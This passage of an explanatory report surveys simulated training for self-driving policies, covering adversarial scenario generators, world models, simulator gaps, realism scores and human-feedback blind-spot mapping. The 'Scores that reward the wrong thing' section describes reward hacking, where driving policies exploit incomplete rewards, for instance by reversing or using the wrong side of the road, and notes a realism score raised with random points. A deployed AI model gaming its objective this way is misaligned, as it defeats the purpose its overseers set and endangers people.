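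However, the attacks in this test came from the same VILTA attacker that its policy had trained against. In normal traffic the lead was smaller, with crash rates of 21%, 25% and 29%. CAT's policy also had fewer collisions per kilometre there than VILTA's (1.6 against 4.8), and its collisions were slower. Each figure averages only three training runs, and all the figures come from simulation.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* reports a fairer test. Its method, ADV-0, runs in the MetaDrive simulator on scenes from Waymo's public collection of recorded traffic. In each scene, the attacker proposes several paths for another vehicle. A quick formula estimates how much reward the driving policy would earn against each path by comparing it with paths the policy has recently driven. The program, not a person, labels the path with the lower estimate in each pair as "preferred",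 and training shifts the attacker towards paths like it. The program repeats this labelling as the policy improves.

The attacker is also penalized for departing from a model of normal traffic. Because its objective is to lower the policy's total reward, not only to cause crashes, it also finds scenes where the car stalls at an intersection or strays from its route.

The table shows how often policies crashed after different kinds of training, averaged over six reinforcement learning algorithms. The five test sets are unaltered recordings and scenes from four attackers.

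| Training method | Crash rate in unaltered recordings | Average crash rate over five test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 32.0% |
| Rule-based attacker | 20.1% | 28.7% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0 without preference learning | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 24.0% |

ADV-0's policies crashed less than CAT's even in scenes made by CAT's own attacker (27.1% against 31.3%). The VILTA experiment had no equivalent test. ADV-0's policies also did better on real dangerous moments that the researchers picked out of the recordings and replayed in the simulator. When the other traffic could react, they had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% for CAT's and 90% for policies trained on recorded traffic alone. The results show that attacks improve training, but a policy that crashes in 16% of unaltered recordings is still a research prototype.

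Both teams found that too much danger makes training worse. ADV-0 has a setting that controls how strongly the attacker favours the worst path, and the policy learned less when the attacker nearly always chose it. Chen and colleagues varied how often their attacker appeared. On drives with attacks in its training town, the policy crashed 50% of the time when there was one dangerous scene for every two normal ones, and 30% of the time when there was one for every eight.

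ADV-0 also comes with a theorem about real roads, which sets a floor under the reward a policy will earn there. The floor is the policy's reward against the attacker, minus a penalty that grows with the difference between the attacker's traffic and normal traffic. The theorem measures this difference by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

real reward ≥ reward against the attacker − (γ√2/(1 − γ)) × V × √(KL divergence)

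V is the largest reward the policy can expect, and γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, the penalty is 140 × V × √(KL divergence). The floor is above zero only if the divergence is below about 0.00005, which would make the attacker almost indistinguishable from normal traffic. The theorem also assumes that real traffic stays close to the traffic model. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for ADV-0 than the theorem is.

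VILTA and ADV-0 both change the paths vehicles take, and neither works from camera images. VILTA's policy, for instance, receives a map-like overhead view of the scene. This kind of training can teach a car to brake for a van that cuts in, but not to recognize an ambulance by its appearance.

### Generating what the sensors would record

A simulator used to train perception has to produce camera images and, for many cars, lidar scans. One approach is to reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and render it from new positions. This works well close to the original route but poorly in areas the cameras didn't record. A world model can fill in those areas.

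*M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model from the Chinese company Meituan and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The model turns random noise into a few frames of video by removing the noise in steps. It then generates the next few frames from the previous ones and the car's movement. A road map and a box around each object guide the process. Each box specifies the object's position and type, and the developer can also attach a picture and a written description. The model generates all the camera views together with a matching lidar scan. Because the developer has specified where every object is, the video comes with labels for training a detector.

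Cheng and colleagues tried this on a truck carrying large trees. Seen from behind, the branches hide almost the whole truck, so it hardly looks like a vehicle. Hundreds of thousands of hours of driving had yielded fewer than five clips of such a truck.

The general model could not reliably generate objects this rare, so the team adapted it with the few real clips. Half the examples in this extra training showed the rare truck and half showed ordinary driving, to preserve the model's ability to generate ordinary scenes. The team also left the original network unchanged and trained only a small set of added parameters, which took a few hundred steps.

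They then generated 500 ten-second clips of tree-carrying trucks in varied surroundings and added them to 50,000 real clips. A detector trained on the real clips alone found one of the 99 labelled examples of these trucks in the test set, a recall of 1.0%. With the synthetic clips added, the detector found 69, a recall of 69.7%. Its score on ordinary objects, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms, barely changed, from 66.7% to 66.8%.

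This is a large effect from a small addition, and it is directly relevant to the ambulance that a car classifies as a large white car. But the 99 examples are labelled boxes in individual frames, and Cheng and colleagues do not report how many different trucks they show. At ten frames a second, a single truck in view for ten seconds would produce about a hundred. The team also didn't try repeatedly showing the detector the few real clips, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a world model. They tested only detection, and leave to future work whether a driving policy would respond better in a closed-loop test.

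Another AI model judged whether the generated objects looked as requested. They matched their reference pictures in 63% of cases. Real video scored 87% on the same test, so the judge makes mistakes, but the generated objects still scored 24 points lower. An older world model scored only 13%, though it had not received the reference pictures.

Another approach is to keep the real hazard and generate only what surrounds it. Dashcams record many rare events, but they face forwards, and most driving policies also need side and rear views. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that works out the camera's path from the video and then generates the missing views. The side views overlap slightly with the front one, so the system can reuse part of the same frame. For the rear views it uses earlier frames, since the road now behind the car was in front of it a few seconds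 ago. A generative model fills in the areas that these frames don't show.

Liu and colleagues used such data to train Alpamayo R1, a driving model that takes in video and outputs a path, and tested it in closed loop on rare scenes such as work zones and unusual vehicles. Before any extra training, the model collided in 58.8% of the scenes. Training on 10,000 randomly chosen driving sequences reduced the collision rate to 11.1%. Adding rare events to the training data reduced it to zero, whether the side and rear views were real or generated. Adding more rare scenes from a Waymo dataset then raised it to 5.6%.

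These percentages correspond to about 18 test scenes, so 11.1% is two collisions and 5.6% is one. The test is too small to show how much the rare events helped, and most of the improvement came from the random sequences. The results suggest that generated side views can substitute for real ones, which would make many dashcam videos useful for training.

Waymo has the most ambitious published system. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the company announced its world model on 6 February 2026. The model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that learned from a huge and varied collection of videos. Waymo argues that this training gives its model an advantage over simulators trained only on a company's own driving records, because the model can generate scenes that no Waymo car has recorded. Further training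 taught the model to generate lidar scans along with the camera images.

Waymo says its engineers can change a scene in three ways. They can describe the scene they want in words ("snow", "night"), rearrange the road, traffic lights and other road users, or make the car drive differently than it originally did. Changing the car's driving lets them test whether a car that gave way could safely have gone ahead. Like OpenLongTail, Waymo's model can start from an ordinary dashcam video, which Waymo says gives the most realistic results because the scene really happened.

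All of this is Waymo's own account. The company says its cars have driven billions of miles in simulation, but it doesn't report how much better they drive after training in the new model's scenes. It gives no figures comparable to M4World's recall before and after. The examples it chose to show include a lion, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. None shows an ambulance, a school bus or a police officer directing traffic.

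## What does simulated training leave out?

Simulated training can fall short in four main ways. The hazard may be missing from the simulator. It may be present but look wrong to the car's sensors. The simulated people around it may behave differently from real ones. Even if these are all accurate, the scoring may be wrong, so that training rewards bad driving or a test passes it.

### Hazards that nobody included

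Suppose a developer builds a simulator with 20 settings, such as the weather, the time of day, the number of lanes and the gap to the car ahead, and gives each setting five values. The simulator can then produce 5²⁰ different scenes, or about 95 trillion. Running them all at ten million scenes a second would take about 110 days. If none of the settings adds an emergency vehicle, the policy will not have encountered an ambulance even after training on every scene.

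Suppose someone adds a 21st setting for emergency vehicles, with five values: none, ambulance, fire engine, marked police car and unmarked police car. Four fifths of all possible scenes now contain an emergency vehicle, but the hard part was thinking to add the setting.

Real simulators have omissions like this. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (Chen and Kuo, 2026) describes an entry in a contest to train lidar detectors for roadside sensors at two junctions, in Hannover and Los Angeles. Contestants could train only on synthetic data. The organisers supplied digital twins, or simulated copies, of the junctions and scored the detectors on real scans. Neither twin contained walking pedestrians, although the detectors had to find pedestrians at both junctions. Chen and Kuo built their own pedestrians out of capsules and ellipsoids, and matched the number of lidar points on each one to the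 number on real pedestrians at the same distance.

The twins also lacked harmless objects, so the detector mistook such objects for pedestrians. In real scans from Los Angeles, two thirds of the confident pedestrian detections were on bollards, bins, signposts, shrubs, parked bicycles and similar low objects. The training scenes contained no bins, so the detector couldn't learn from them that a bin isn't a person. Chen and Kuo added eight kinds of street clutter to the scenes.

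These omissions were fairly easy to find because the contest listed people among its targets and the entrants had real scans for comparison. If the simulation had left out something that appears in one real scan in a million, the entrants might not have noticed.

### Sensor data that looks wrong

To measure how much appearance matters, researchers need real and simulated versions of the same scene. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, built such pairs from recordings of two urban districts in South Korea. They placed each recorded drive in a digital twin of the district, replaced every car, bus and truck with a similar one from the simulator's library, and worked out where the sensors had been. The simulator then rendered what the cameras would have recorded, and a generative model altered those images to look like photographs.

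The team took three detectors trained on real images and tested them on all three versions. The scores are mean average precision, which is out of 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there.

| Detector | Real images | Rendered copies | Repainted copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

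The detectors lost roughly half their score on the rendered copies. Repainting recovered about a quarter of the loss for FCOS3D and DETR3D, and less for PETR. The corners of the simulated vehicles were also misplaced by 0.57 metres on average, so appearance doesn't explain the whole loss.

The effect is larger when the simulator supplies the training images. FCOS3D scored only 6.9 on real images after training on the raw renderings. It scored 33.9 after training on repainted versions of the same scenes and 37.6 after training on the real ones. Repainting therefore made the simulated images almost as useful as real ones, at least for detecting cars, buses and trucks. (Three of the five researchers worked for the simulator's maker, MORAI, at the time.)

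It is less clear that this would work for an ambulance. The repainting model learned from real daytime recordings of the same two districts. It keeps each vehicle in place but invents new colours, textures and lighting. This doesn't matter for an ordinary car, but an ambulance may differ from a white van mainly in its markings and lights, which the model might change. The study also doesn't cover flashing lights in the dark, where the Ben-Gurion University team found the worst effects on detectors.

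Simulated lidar scans can also get the size and point density of vehicles wrong. In Chen and Kuo's Hannover twin, the scanned cars were 3.4 metres long, compared with 4.0 metres for real cars, and had about half as many points. Trucks in the Los Angeles twin were 5.2 metres long instead of 7.8. After Chen and Kuo rebuilt the Hannover cars at their real size and density, the detectors' score for real cars rose from about 56 to about 63 out of 100. They had to measure real cars first, and a developer simulating a rare vehicle may have few real examples to measure.

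### Road users who don't behave like people

A simulator also needs a way to control the other road users. One option is self-play, in which every road user is a copy of the policy in training. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a policy this way on the equivalent of about 63 years of driving and tested it on 10,000 new scenes. Its collision rate was 1.0% among copies of itself, but 2.7% when the other road users followed paths that real people had taken.

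Replayed road users don't react, so some of them rear-end a car that a real driver would have avoided. But the policy's at-fault collision rate was still 2.1%. Self-play had taught the policy habits that worked better among copies of itself than among people, such as driving through narrow gaps instead of waiting.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained an imitation model on 30 minutes of recorded human driving and penalised the policy for departing from it during self-play, which cut the at-fault collision rate to 0.7%. Ten minutes of driving was not enough. At-fault collisions fell to 1.4%, but collisions of all kinds rose to 3.9%. The road users in these scenes were ordinary cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and half an hour of typical driving is unlikely to include an officer waving traffic through a red light.

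The usual measure of whether simulated road users resemble real ones comes from an annual contest, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Each competing program receives the start of a recorded traffic scene and simulates what happens next. According to *ECoSim* (2026), a program must control up to 128 road users for 8 seconds and produce 32 versions of each scene.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that the contest's realism score measures how probable the recorded behaviour was, judging by the simulated versions. If the real driver slowed to 10 mph, the score is high when many of the 32 simulated drivers did much the same and low when all of them carried on at 30 mph. The organisers compare speed, acceleration, turning, distance to other road users and to the road edge, and several other measures, then combine the results into a number between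 0 and 1, with extra weight on collisions. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that the 2025 edition added traffic-light violations.

Very different programs get fairly similar scores. SUMO, a traffic simulator with far fewer parameters than the learned models, scored 0.653 on the 2024 edition, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). The learned model in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) scored 0.7145 on the 2025 edition and trailed the leaders mainly on collisions and driving off the road. The measures change every year, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

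The score is an average over many scenes, so it can hide failures in rare ones, just as a classifier's 99.95% accuracy hid its failure on every ambulance. None of the measures records whether a driver pulled over for a siren, though pulling over would change the driver's speed and distance to the road edge.

The score also compares the behavior of simulated road users only with what people did in the original recording. If the car under test stops in an ambulance's way and the original car did not, no recording shows how the ambulance driver would have responded.

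### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Cornelisse and colleagues trained a driving policy with a reward of +1 for reaching its destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They warn that a policy with this reward may learn to reach its destination by driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. An earlier self-play system, GIGAFLOW, needed nine separately tuned reward terms to produce natural driving.

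Zeng and Dong add that a policy can learn to exploit whatever an incomplete reward leaves out, which researchers call reward hacking. Rewarding safety can also make a policy so cautious that it handles complicated traffic badly.

Tests can also miss how a driving model's errors compound. Researchers often score models on fixed recordings, which reset the car to the human driver's position at every step. Zeng and Dong cite work in which models with similar errors on recordings completed between 20% and 100% of difficult city drives in closed-loop tests, where the car's position depends on the model's earlier actions.

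Synthetic scans can score highly for realism without being useful. Chen and Kuo's contest awarded 40% of the marks for how closely synthetic scans resembled real ones. Chen and Kuo divided the space around the sensor into small cells, counted how many points real scans had in each, and filled the cells to match. They placed about 71% of the points at random within their cells, without modelling any object. The realism score for Hannover rose from 0.589 to 0.947, close to the 0.949 that real scans scored when compared with each other.

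However, their detectors scored only 20 out of 100 on real scans from Hannover. They still won that part of the contest, and about two thirds of their marks came from realism. The detection score was probably too harsh. In similar real scans, about a fifth of the labelled cars contained no lidar points, so no detector could have found them.

Tests on rare objects are also easy to misread because they contain so few of them. Adjusting the length of detected trucks raised the truck score by almost 10 points on the scans Chen and Kuo used for checking, but lowered it by 2 on the contest's own scans. The first set showed only a handful of different trucks, and the adjustment had fitted those.

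### Whether more varied scenes help

*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that varied scenes do not necessarily help the policy under test. Two scenes may both end in a crash, one because the policy recognised another car too late and the other because it steered indecisively. A generator that only counts crashes treats these scenes as equally useful, so it may keep producing plausible, varied scenes that never test the policy's actual weakness.

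Their system, also called SPHINX, starts by looking for that weakness. It runs the policy in a simulator and records which parts of each image influenced the decision, how uncertain the decision was and how abruptly the controls changed. A model that interprets images and text then reviews the worst stretches and writes a diagnosis. In one run, a car approached on the wrong side of the road. The policy hardly steered, kept accelerating and braked hard only in the last frame, so it was labelled "hesitant". A language model then planned new scenes that required earlier braking, and the team retrained the policy on them.

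Do and colleagues compared SPHINX with ChatScene and LLM-Attacker, two generators that don't diagnose the policy in this way. They retrained four driving policies on scenes from each and tested them on five kinds of hazard, including cut-ins, sudden braking and wrong-way drivers. A drive succeeded if the car finished it without an infraction.

| Source of extra training scenes | Average success rate of the four policies |
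|---|---|
| None | 22–37% |
| ChatScene | 42–54% |
| LLM-Attacker | 58–70% |
| SPHINX | 86–93% |

The varied but untargeted scenes still helped a great deal, though less than the targeted ones. SPHINX's lead may be inflated because the test pooled scenes from all three generators, including SPHINX's own. Do and colleagues give no separate results for scenes that SPHINX did not make. They also describe MILE as one of the four policies but report results for TCP instead.

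SPHINX can only diagnose failures that happen in its simulator, so if the simulator has no ambulances, it will miss a policy's failure to make way for them. Read literally, one of its checks would exclude an ambulance crossing on red, because it requires other vehicles to obey signals and rights of way.

Zeng and Dong warn that steering a generator towards danger may make it produce only a narrow set of cases, though they don't measure how often this happens. For example, if cut-ins reliably produce dangerous scenes, the generator may produce little else. Zeng and Dong also find that the field lacks standard ways to measure how much of the range of rare events a generator covers, how realistic its scenes are, and whether training on them makes driving safer in closed-loop tests.

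The number of simulated scenes doesn't measure how many kinds of hazard they cover, because 10,000 cut-ins count the same as 10,000 different hazards. A developer could list hazards and check how many the generator produces. This would reveal a generator that produces mostly cut-ins, but not one that omits hazards missing from the list.

### Once someone knows about the hazard

A defender of simulation could accept all this and reply that the limit affects finding hazards more than training for them. Once developers know about a hazard, they can add it to the simulation, and the policy can practise handling it thousands of times. The trucks carrying trees are good evidence for this, since generated clips raised the share of them that a detector found from 1% to 70%. Chen and Kuo's artificial pedestrians are too, because the Hannover twin had no people in it, yet after training on the added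 pedestrians, the detectors scored 37 out of 100 for people in one set of real scans.

The reply is largely right for hazards that developers understand well, both in what they look like and in how the car should respond. Developers still have to act on that knowledge, which Uber failed to do with jaywalking pedestrians.

World models strengthen the reply because they can recombine what is in their training recordings. A model trained on clips of ambulances and clips of snow may be able to generate an ambulance in snow, so nobody has to record that combination. It might even generate a fire hose lying across a lane when nobody has requested one.

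A world model that faithfully reproduced its training records would generate fire hoses about as rarely as they appear there. Steering it towards danger would produce more of them only if someone had defined danger to include hoses. If the car then drove over a hose and the reward didn't penalize that, the simulator would record a successful drive. Zeng and Dong also report that long generated sequences tend to drift, with objects disappearing or vehicles moving in physically impossible ways.

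Simulated training is weakest for hazards when nobody knows well how they unfold in reality. An engineer can easily add an ambulance in a narrow street, but must also decide what its driver does when a robotaxi stops in front of it. The driver might wait, mount the kerb, or back out and find another route. If simulated ambulances always wait and then get through, the driving policy may learn that stopping is good enough.

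A developer can hedge by simulating many different ambulance drivers and hoping that real ones fall within the range. Checking this requires real encounters, though perhaps not many, given that Cornelisse and colleagues used 30 minutes of human driving. Ambulances getting past stopped robotaxis are harder to record than ordinary driving, because a developer has to stage the encounters or wait until its cars get in the way.

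## How can human feedback reveal what the simulator missed?

A person watching a car drive can object to a mistake that nobody thought to simulate. But the objection applies to one moment on one road, and a developer needs to know where else the car would make the same mistake.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues published a method for working this out in 2018. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020), Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues tested it further and fixed some of its weaknesses. The method maps the situations in which the car should ask a person what to do, but it doesn't teach the car how to respond to an ambulance.

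### Two situations that look the same to the car

A delivery van, a motorhome and an ambulance may all register with the policy as "large white vehicle close behind." This ambiguity allows a more exact definition of a blind spot.

Write o for a situation as the policy perceives it, π(o) for the action the policy chooses there, and s for a real situation. A person judges each action a in its real situation, so that A(s, a) is 0 if the action is acceptable and 1 if it isn't. Then o is a blind spot if:

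A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one real situation s that the policy perceives as o

Taken literally, this covers a lot of ordinary driving, since a child might run out from behind almost any parked van. The method therefore uses the objections people have made to estimate the probability that each perceived situation is a blind spot.

Since the policy can't tell an ambulance from a van, retraining can only teach it to pull over for every large white vehicle or for none. Suppose that blocking an ambulance is 100 times as bad as pulling over needlessly. If one large white vehicle in 10 is an ambulance, the retrained policy will pull over for all of them, even though nine of every 10 stops are needless. If only one in 1,000 is an ambulance, it will keep blocking ambulances, because 999 needless stops are worse than one blocked ambulance.

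Asking for help avoids this problem because the person can tell the two situations apart. If a question is a twentieth as bad as a needless stop, asking about all 1,000 vehicles is as bad as 50 needless stops, which is half as bad as blocking the one ambulance. This assumes that the person answers correctly and in time, and that they have the information the policy lacks. A remote assistant looking through the car's cameras may recognise an ambulance at once, but can't hear the siren if the car has no microphone.

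### Why the car doesn't ask by itself

A car could ask for help whenever its confidence is low, but it may be wrong even when its confidence is high. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues call these confident errors unknown unknowns in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016). A known unknown is an error that the model makes with low confidence.

Their example is an image classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn to use colour alone. It would then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence, so searching its least confident answers wouldn't reveal the mistake.

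Lakkaraju and colleagues search through the confident answers instead. Their program groups pictures that have similar features and confidence scores, then gets the true label of one picture from each group. After that, it picks more often from groups that have already yielded errors, while still trying groups it has sampled little. In the test on cats and dogs, it repeatedly sampled the groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and seldom the white cats. When it could check only a fifth of the pictures, it did better than checking the least confident answers or checking at random.

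This works well on a stored collection of pictures, where checking one endangers nobody. Driving is harder because, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out, successive moments of a drive depend on each other, several actions may be acceptable at the same moment, and some mistakes are catastrophic. The missing knowledge is also different, because the classifier could have used the noses and whiskers in the pictures of white dogs, whereas the policy in the ambulance example has no feature that separates an ambulance from a white car.

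### Corrections, demonstrations and their noise

The method first collects labels from a person's corrections or demonstrations. With corrections, the software records "acceptable" for the situation it perceived if the person lets an action pass, and "unacceptable" if the person steps in.

The person responds to the real situation, but the software can only record the label under the situation it perceived. "Large white vehicle close behind" may therefore have dozens of acceptable labels from encounters with vans and one unacceptable label from an encounter with an ambulance. The researchers call this state representation noise. Because of it, a situation can't be proven safe by acceptable labels, however many there are, while a single unacceptable label is enough to prove that it is a blind spot.

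With demonstrations, the software records a possible error whenever the person's action differs from the one it would have taken. Both actions may be fine, so this adds a second kind of noise, called action mismatch noise.

The developer can remove this second kind of noise by reviewing the mismatches with the person afterwards and asking whether the policy's choice would have been acceptable. In the experiments, though, this often made things worse.

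### What twenty clean labels prove

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that "large white vehicle close behind" is a blind spot. A safety driver then watches the car meet 20 such vehicles and never objects. How much should this lower the developer's estimate?

The answer depends on how many large white vehicles would be ambulances if the situation were a blind spot. If the share is r, the chance of meeting none in n encounters is (1 − r)ⁿ. Write p for the developer's initial estimate. The chance that the situation is still a blind spot after n clean labels is then:

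p(1 − r)ⁿ / [p(1 − r)ⁿ + (1 − p)]

| Share of ambulances (r) | Chance of 20 clean labels in a blind spot | Remaining chance of a blind spot | Clean labels needed to reach 1.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 1.3% | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 8.3% | about 210 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 9.8% | about 2,100 |

Twenty clean labels are good evidence against a blind spot if ambulances are common, but almost no evidence if only one in 1,000 encounters involves an ambulance, because even with a blind spot, all 20 labels would be clean 98% of the time. The labels must also come from separate encounters. Twenty camera frames of the same delivery van count as one piece of evidence, even if the software stores them as 20.

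### From labels to a map

The next step combines the conflicting labels into one judgement for each perceived situation. A majority vote is unsuitable because, as MIT CSAIL explains, it would label the ambulance situation safe if the car acted acceptably nine times out of ten.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a common way of combining answers from unreliable labellers. It estimates what share of situations are blind spots, and how often blind spots and safe situations are each labelled "unacceptable". It starts with a rough guess about whether each situation is a blind spot, based on the share of its labels that are "unacceptable". It then calculates the share of blind spots and the two labelling rates from these guesses, uses the results to revise the guesses, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

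Suppose that 10% of situations are blind spots, and that demonstrations show a mismatch 30% of the time in blind spots and 5% of the time in safe situations. A situation with three mismatches in ten labels then has the following probability of being a blind spot:

0.1 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁷ / (0.1 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁷ + 0.9 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁷) ≈ 74%

A majority vote would have called it safe by seven to three.

For corrections, the researchers set the rate of "unacceptable" labels in safe situations to zero, so a single objection is enough to mark a situation as a blind spot. This assumes that nobody objects by mistake. A nervous safety driver who grabbed the wheel beside an ordinary van would permanently mark "large white vehicle close behind" as a blind spot.

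Another weakness is that the algorithm assumes all blind spots draw objections at the same rate. If most draw an objection in one encounter out of ten, it will apply that rate to ambulances too. If ambulances actually draw one in only one encounter out of 100, the algorithm will estimate the remaining risk of a blind spot at 1.3% after 20 clean labels, when the correct figure is 8.3%.

The car will also enter situations that nobody has labeled. The researchers therefore train a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined, to predict blind spots from the features the policy receives. If people objected to the car's actions beside large white vehicles in the left lane, the forest may also flag situations with large white vehicles in the right lane.

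Blind spots are rare in the training data, so a forest could score well by labeling every situation safe. To prevent this, the researchers repeat the blind-spot examples until there are as many of them as safe examples. The forest then predicts blind spots too often, so the researchers use held-out data to adjust the threshold for flagging one. For example, if the Dawid-Skene algorithm estimated that 10% of situations are blind spots, they set the threshold so that the forest flags 10% of the held-out situations.

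In use, the policy acts by itself until it reaches a situation above the threshold. It then requests the right action, carries it out and resumes.

### Results from two games

The researchers tested this in two simple video games. In Catcher, a paddle catches falling fruit. All the fruit is good during training, but in the version that stands in for the real world, some fruit on the right is bad and the paddle should move away from it. The policy receives only the positions of the paddle and the fruit, so its input doesn't show whether a fruit is good or bad.

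In Flappy Bird, a bird flies through gaps between pipes. Training rewards it for flying high and then swooping into the gap. In the altered version, some pipes are copper and cause strong winds, so the bird should approach them low. The policy can't detect what a pipe is made of.

A program trained on the altered games gave feedback in place of a person. The strict version accepted only the best action. The lenient version rejected only serious mistakes, which is closer to how a safety driver behaves.

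The table shows how well the forest predicted blind spots in Catcher situations for which it had received no labels. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of flagged situations that were blind spots with the share of blind spots that the forest flagged. If both shares were 52%, the score would be 0.52.

| Source of labels | F1, strict | F1, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Random situations, direct labels | 0.994 | 0.700 |
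| Random situations, comparing actions | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |
| Raw demonstrations | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.453 | 0.152 |

Random sampling did best by a wide margin, but nobody can collect labels that way on a road because it would mean placing the car in arbitrary situations, including the moment before a collision. Direct labels in random situations are as trustworthy as corrections, so the gap between 0.700 and 0.520 comes from which situations received labels.

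Predicting blind spots matters only if it leads to better play. In Flappy Bird, with the lenient judge, the policy earned the following rewards:

| When the policy asked for help | Reward | Share of moments when it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −316 | 0% |
| Map from reviewed demonstrations | −373 | 5% |
| Map from raw demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| Map from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Always | 13 | 100% |

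Corrections closed a little over half the gap in score between never asking and always asking, with questions at one moment in seven. That is a good improvement for so few questions, although the score of −125 is still poor. The map from reviewed demonstrations did worse than having no map.

### What careful people never show

A good Catcher player moves away from a bad fruit while it is still far off, so demonstrations don't include positions close to one. Similarly, a careful driver who hears a siren would pull over early, so the recording would not show what to do with an ambulance ten metres behind.

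Raw demonstrations partly make up for this by accident. The policy would move towards the distant bad fruit but the player moves away, so the software counts the mismatch as a possible error and marks the position as a blind spot. Later, the policy requests help at that distance, is advised to move away, and never gets close. In Catcher, this overcautious blind-spot map earned more reward than the map built from corrections, despite its much lower F1 score.

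Reviewing the demonstrations removes the accidental protection. Moving towards a bad fruit that is still far away does no harm yet, so the person confirms that the move was acceptable and the software marks the position as safe. The policy then moves towards the fruit without asking for help and reaches positions that no demonstration covered. In Flappy Bird, the review marked the early part of the approach to copper pipes as safe, and the bird flew high into danger. This explains why the result was poor, but not why it was worse than never asking for help.

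Corrections get closer to the danger because the policy is in control until the person takes over. A sensible safety driver still steers away before the worst part, so the positions past that point receive no labels. The missing labels matter when a drive begins there, as when a car pulls out of a side street directly in front of an ambulance.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried two repairs. In one, the software learns from the corrections data how situations usually follow one another. Whenever a person objects, it predicts where the policy would have gone over the next few steps and marks those situations as unacceptable too. In Catcher, this did about as well as letting the policy run into danger and labelling what happened, which would be too dangerous on a road. In Flappy Bird, it brought the reward closer to the reward from always asking. However, the software may mark some safe situations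 as unacceptable and ask more often than it needs to.

The other fix is to add corrections to the demonstrations. With 250 demonstration labels in Catcher and 1,000 in Flappy Bird, this raised the reward well above what demonstrations achieved alone. This suggests that a developer with a large archive of human driving should run some supervised test drives in addition to collecting more such recordings.

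Imperfect demonstrators were also informative. When the Catcher player chose randomly among acceptable actions instead of the best one, the Dawid-Skene algorithm's accuracy rose from 48% to 93%. Mismatches became more common everywhere, but they were now much more common in blind spots than elsewhere, so blind spots were easier to distinguish.

Yet the reward fell from 45 to −10. The algorithm ranked risks well but underestimated the number of blind spots, so it set the threshold too high and the policy asked for help at 15% of moments instead of 29%. The researchers got much better results when they took a third of the labels from the best player, used those to estimate the number of blind spots, and took the rest from the varied player. They also note that their threshold gives equal weight to missed blind spots and needless questions. A developer who cares more about missed ambulances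 could set it lower.

### The distance from games to roads

Catcher describes each situation with three numbers and Flappy Bird with five, so the same situations recur and collect many labels. A car's cameras almost never produce the same image twice, so a developer would first have to group similar situations. If the groups are too broad, one encounter with an ambulance could cause much of ordinary highway driving to be marked as a blind spot, and if they are too narrow, no group will ever collect 20 labels. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest such a grouping step but did not test one.

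Real people would also give worse labels than the simulated judge, which responded instantly. If a safety driver takes a second and a half to react at 60 mph, the car travels 40 metres in that time, and the software may attach the driver's objection to the wrong situation.

Some of the experiments used 50,000 labels, which is about 14 hours of driving at one label a second. Any developer could collect that much, but it would contain very few rare hazards, whereas the games presented theirs constantly. Fourteen hours at 30 mph covers 420 miles. If rare situations make up 0.03% of driving, as in the Waymo logs that Xu and colleagues searched, only about 200 metres of that distance would involve a rare situation of any kind. Developers would probably have to stage the encounters, which they can only do for hazards they already know about.

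The most serious limit is the assumption that blind spots correlate with features the car can perceive. The policy may have no concept of an ambulance, but if most ambulances are large and white, a map based on size and colour can flag them. If ambulances in some city came in every size and colour, the map would have to flag all vehicles or none. Lakkaraju and colleagues make a related assumption about unknown unknowns, and warn that without informative features no search can do better than random guessing.

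### When the person has blind spots too

The method so far treats the person as always right. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (2019) and built separate maps for the machine and the person. They also moved closer to driving by using a simulated three-lane highway.

The machine had trained among cars and trucks but had never encountered an ambulance. The simulated person knew about ambulances but had practised only on roads without trucks, and drove badly near trucks. The experiment's real world contained both trucks and ambulances, so the task was to decide at each moment whether the machine or the person should drive.

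The machine could detect ambulances here, unlike in the 2018 example, but it had learned to ignore them because they never mattered in training. The software therefore began by identifying which features affected the person's driving but not the machine's. If the person changed lanes when an ambulance was near, the position of the nearest ambulance was probably one of those features.

The software then compared the person's actions with the machine's. If they differed and one of the neglected features was present, it counted the moment as a likely blind spot of the machine. If they differed and no such feature was present, it attributed the difference to the person, who might have made a mistake. To find the person's blind spots, it predicted what the person would have done in the machine's training simulation and checked how much worse that would have been.

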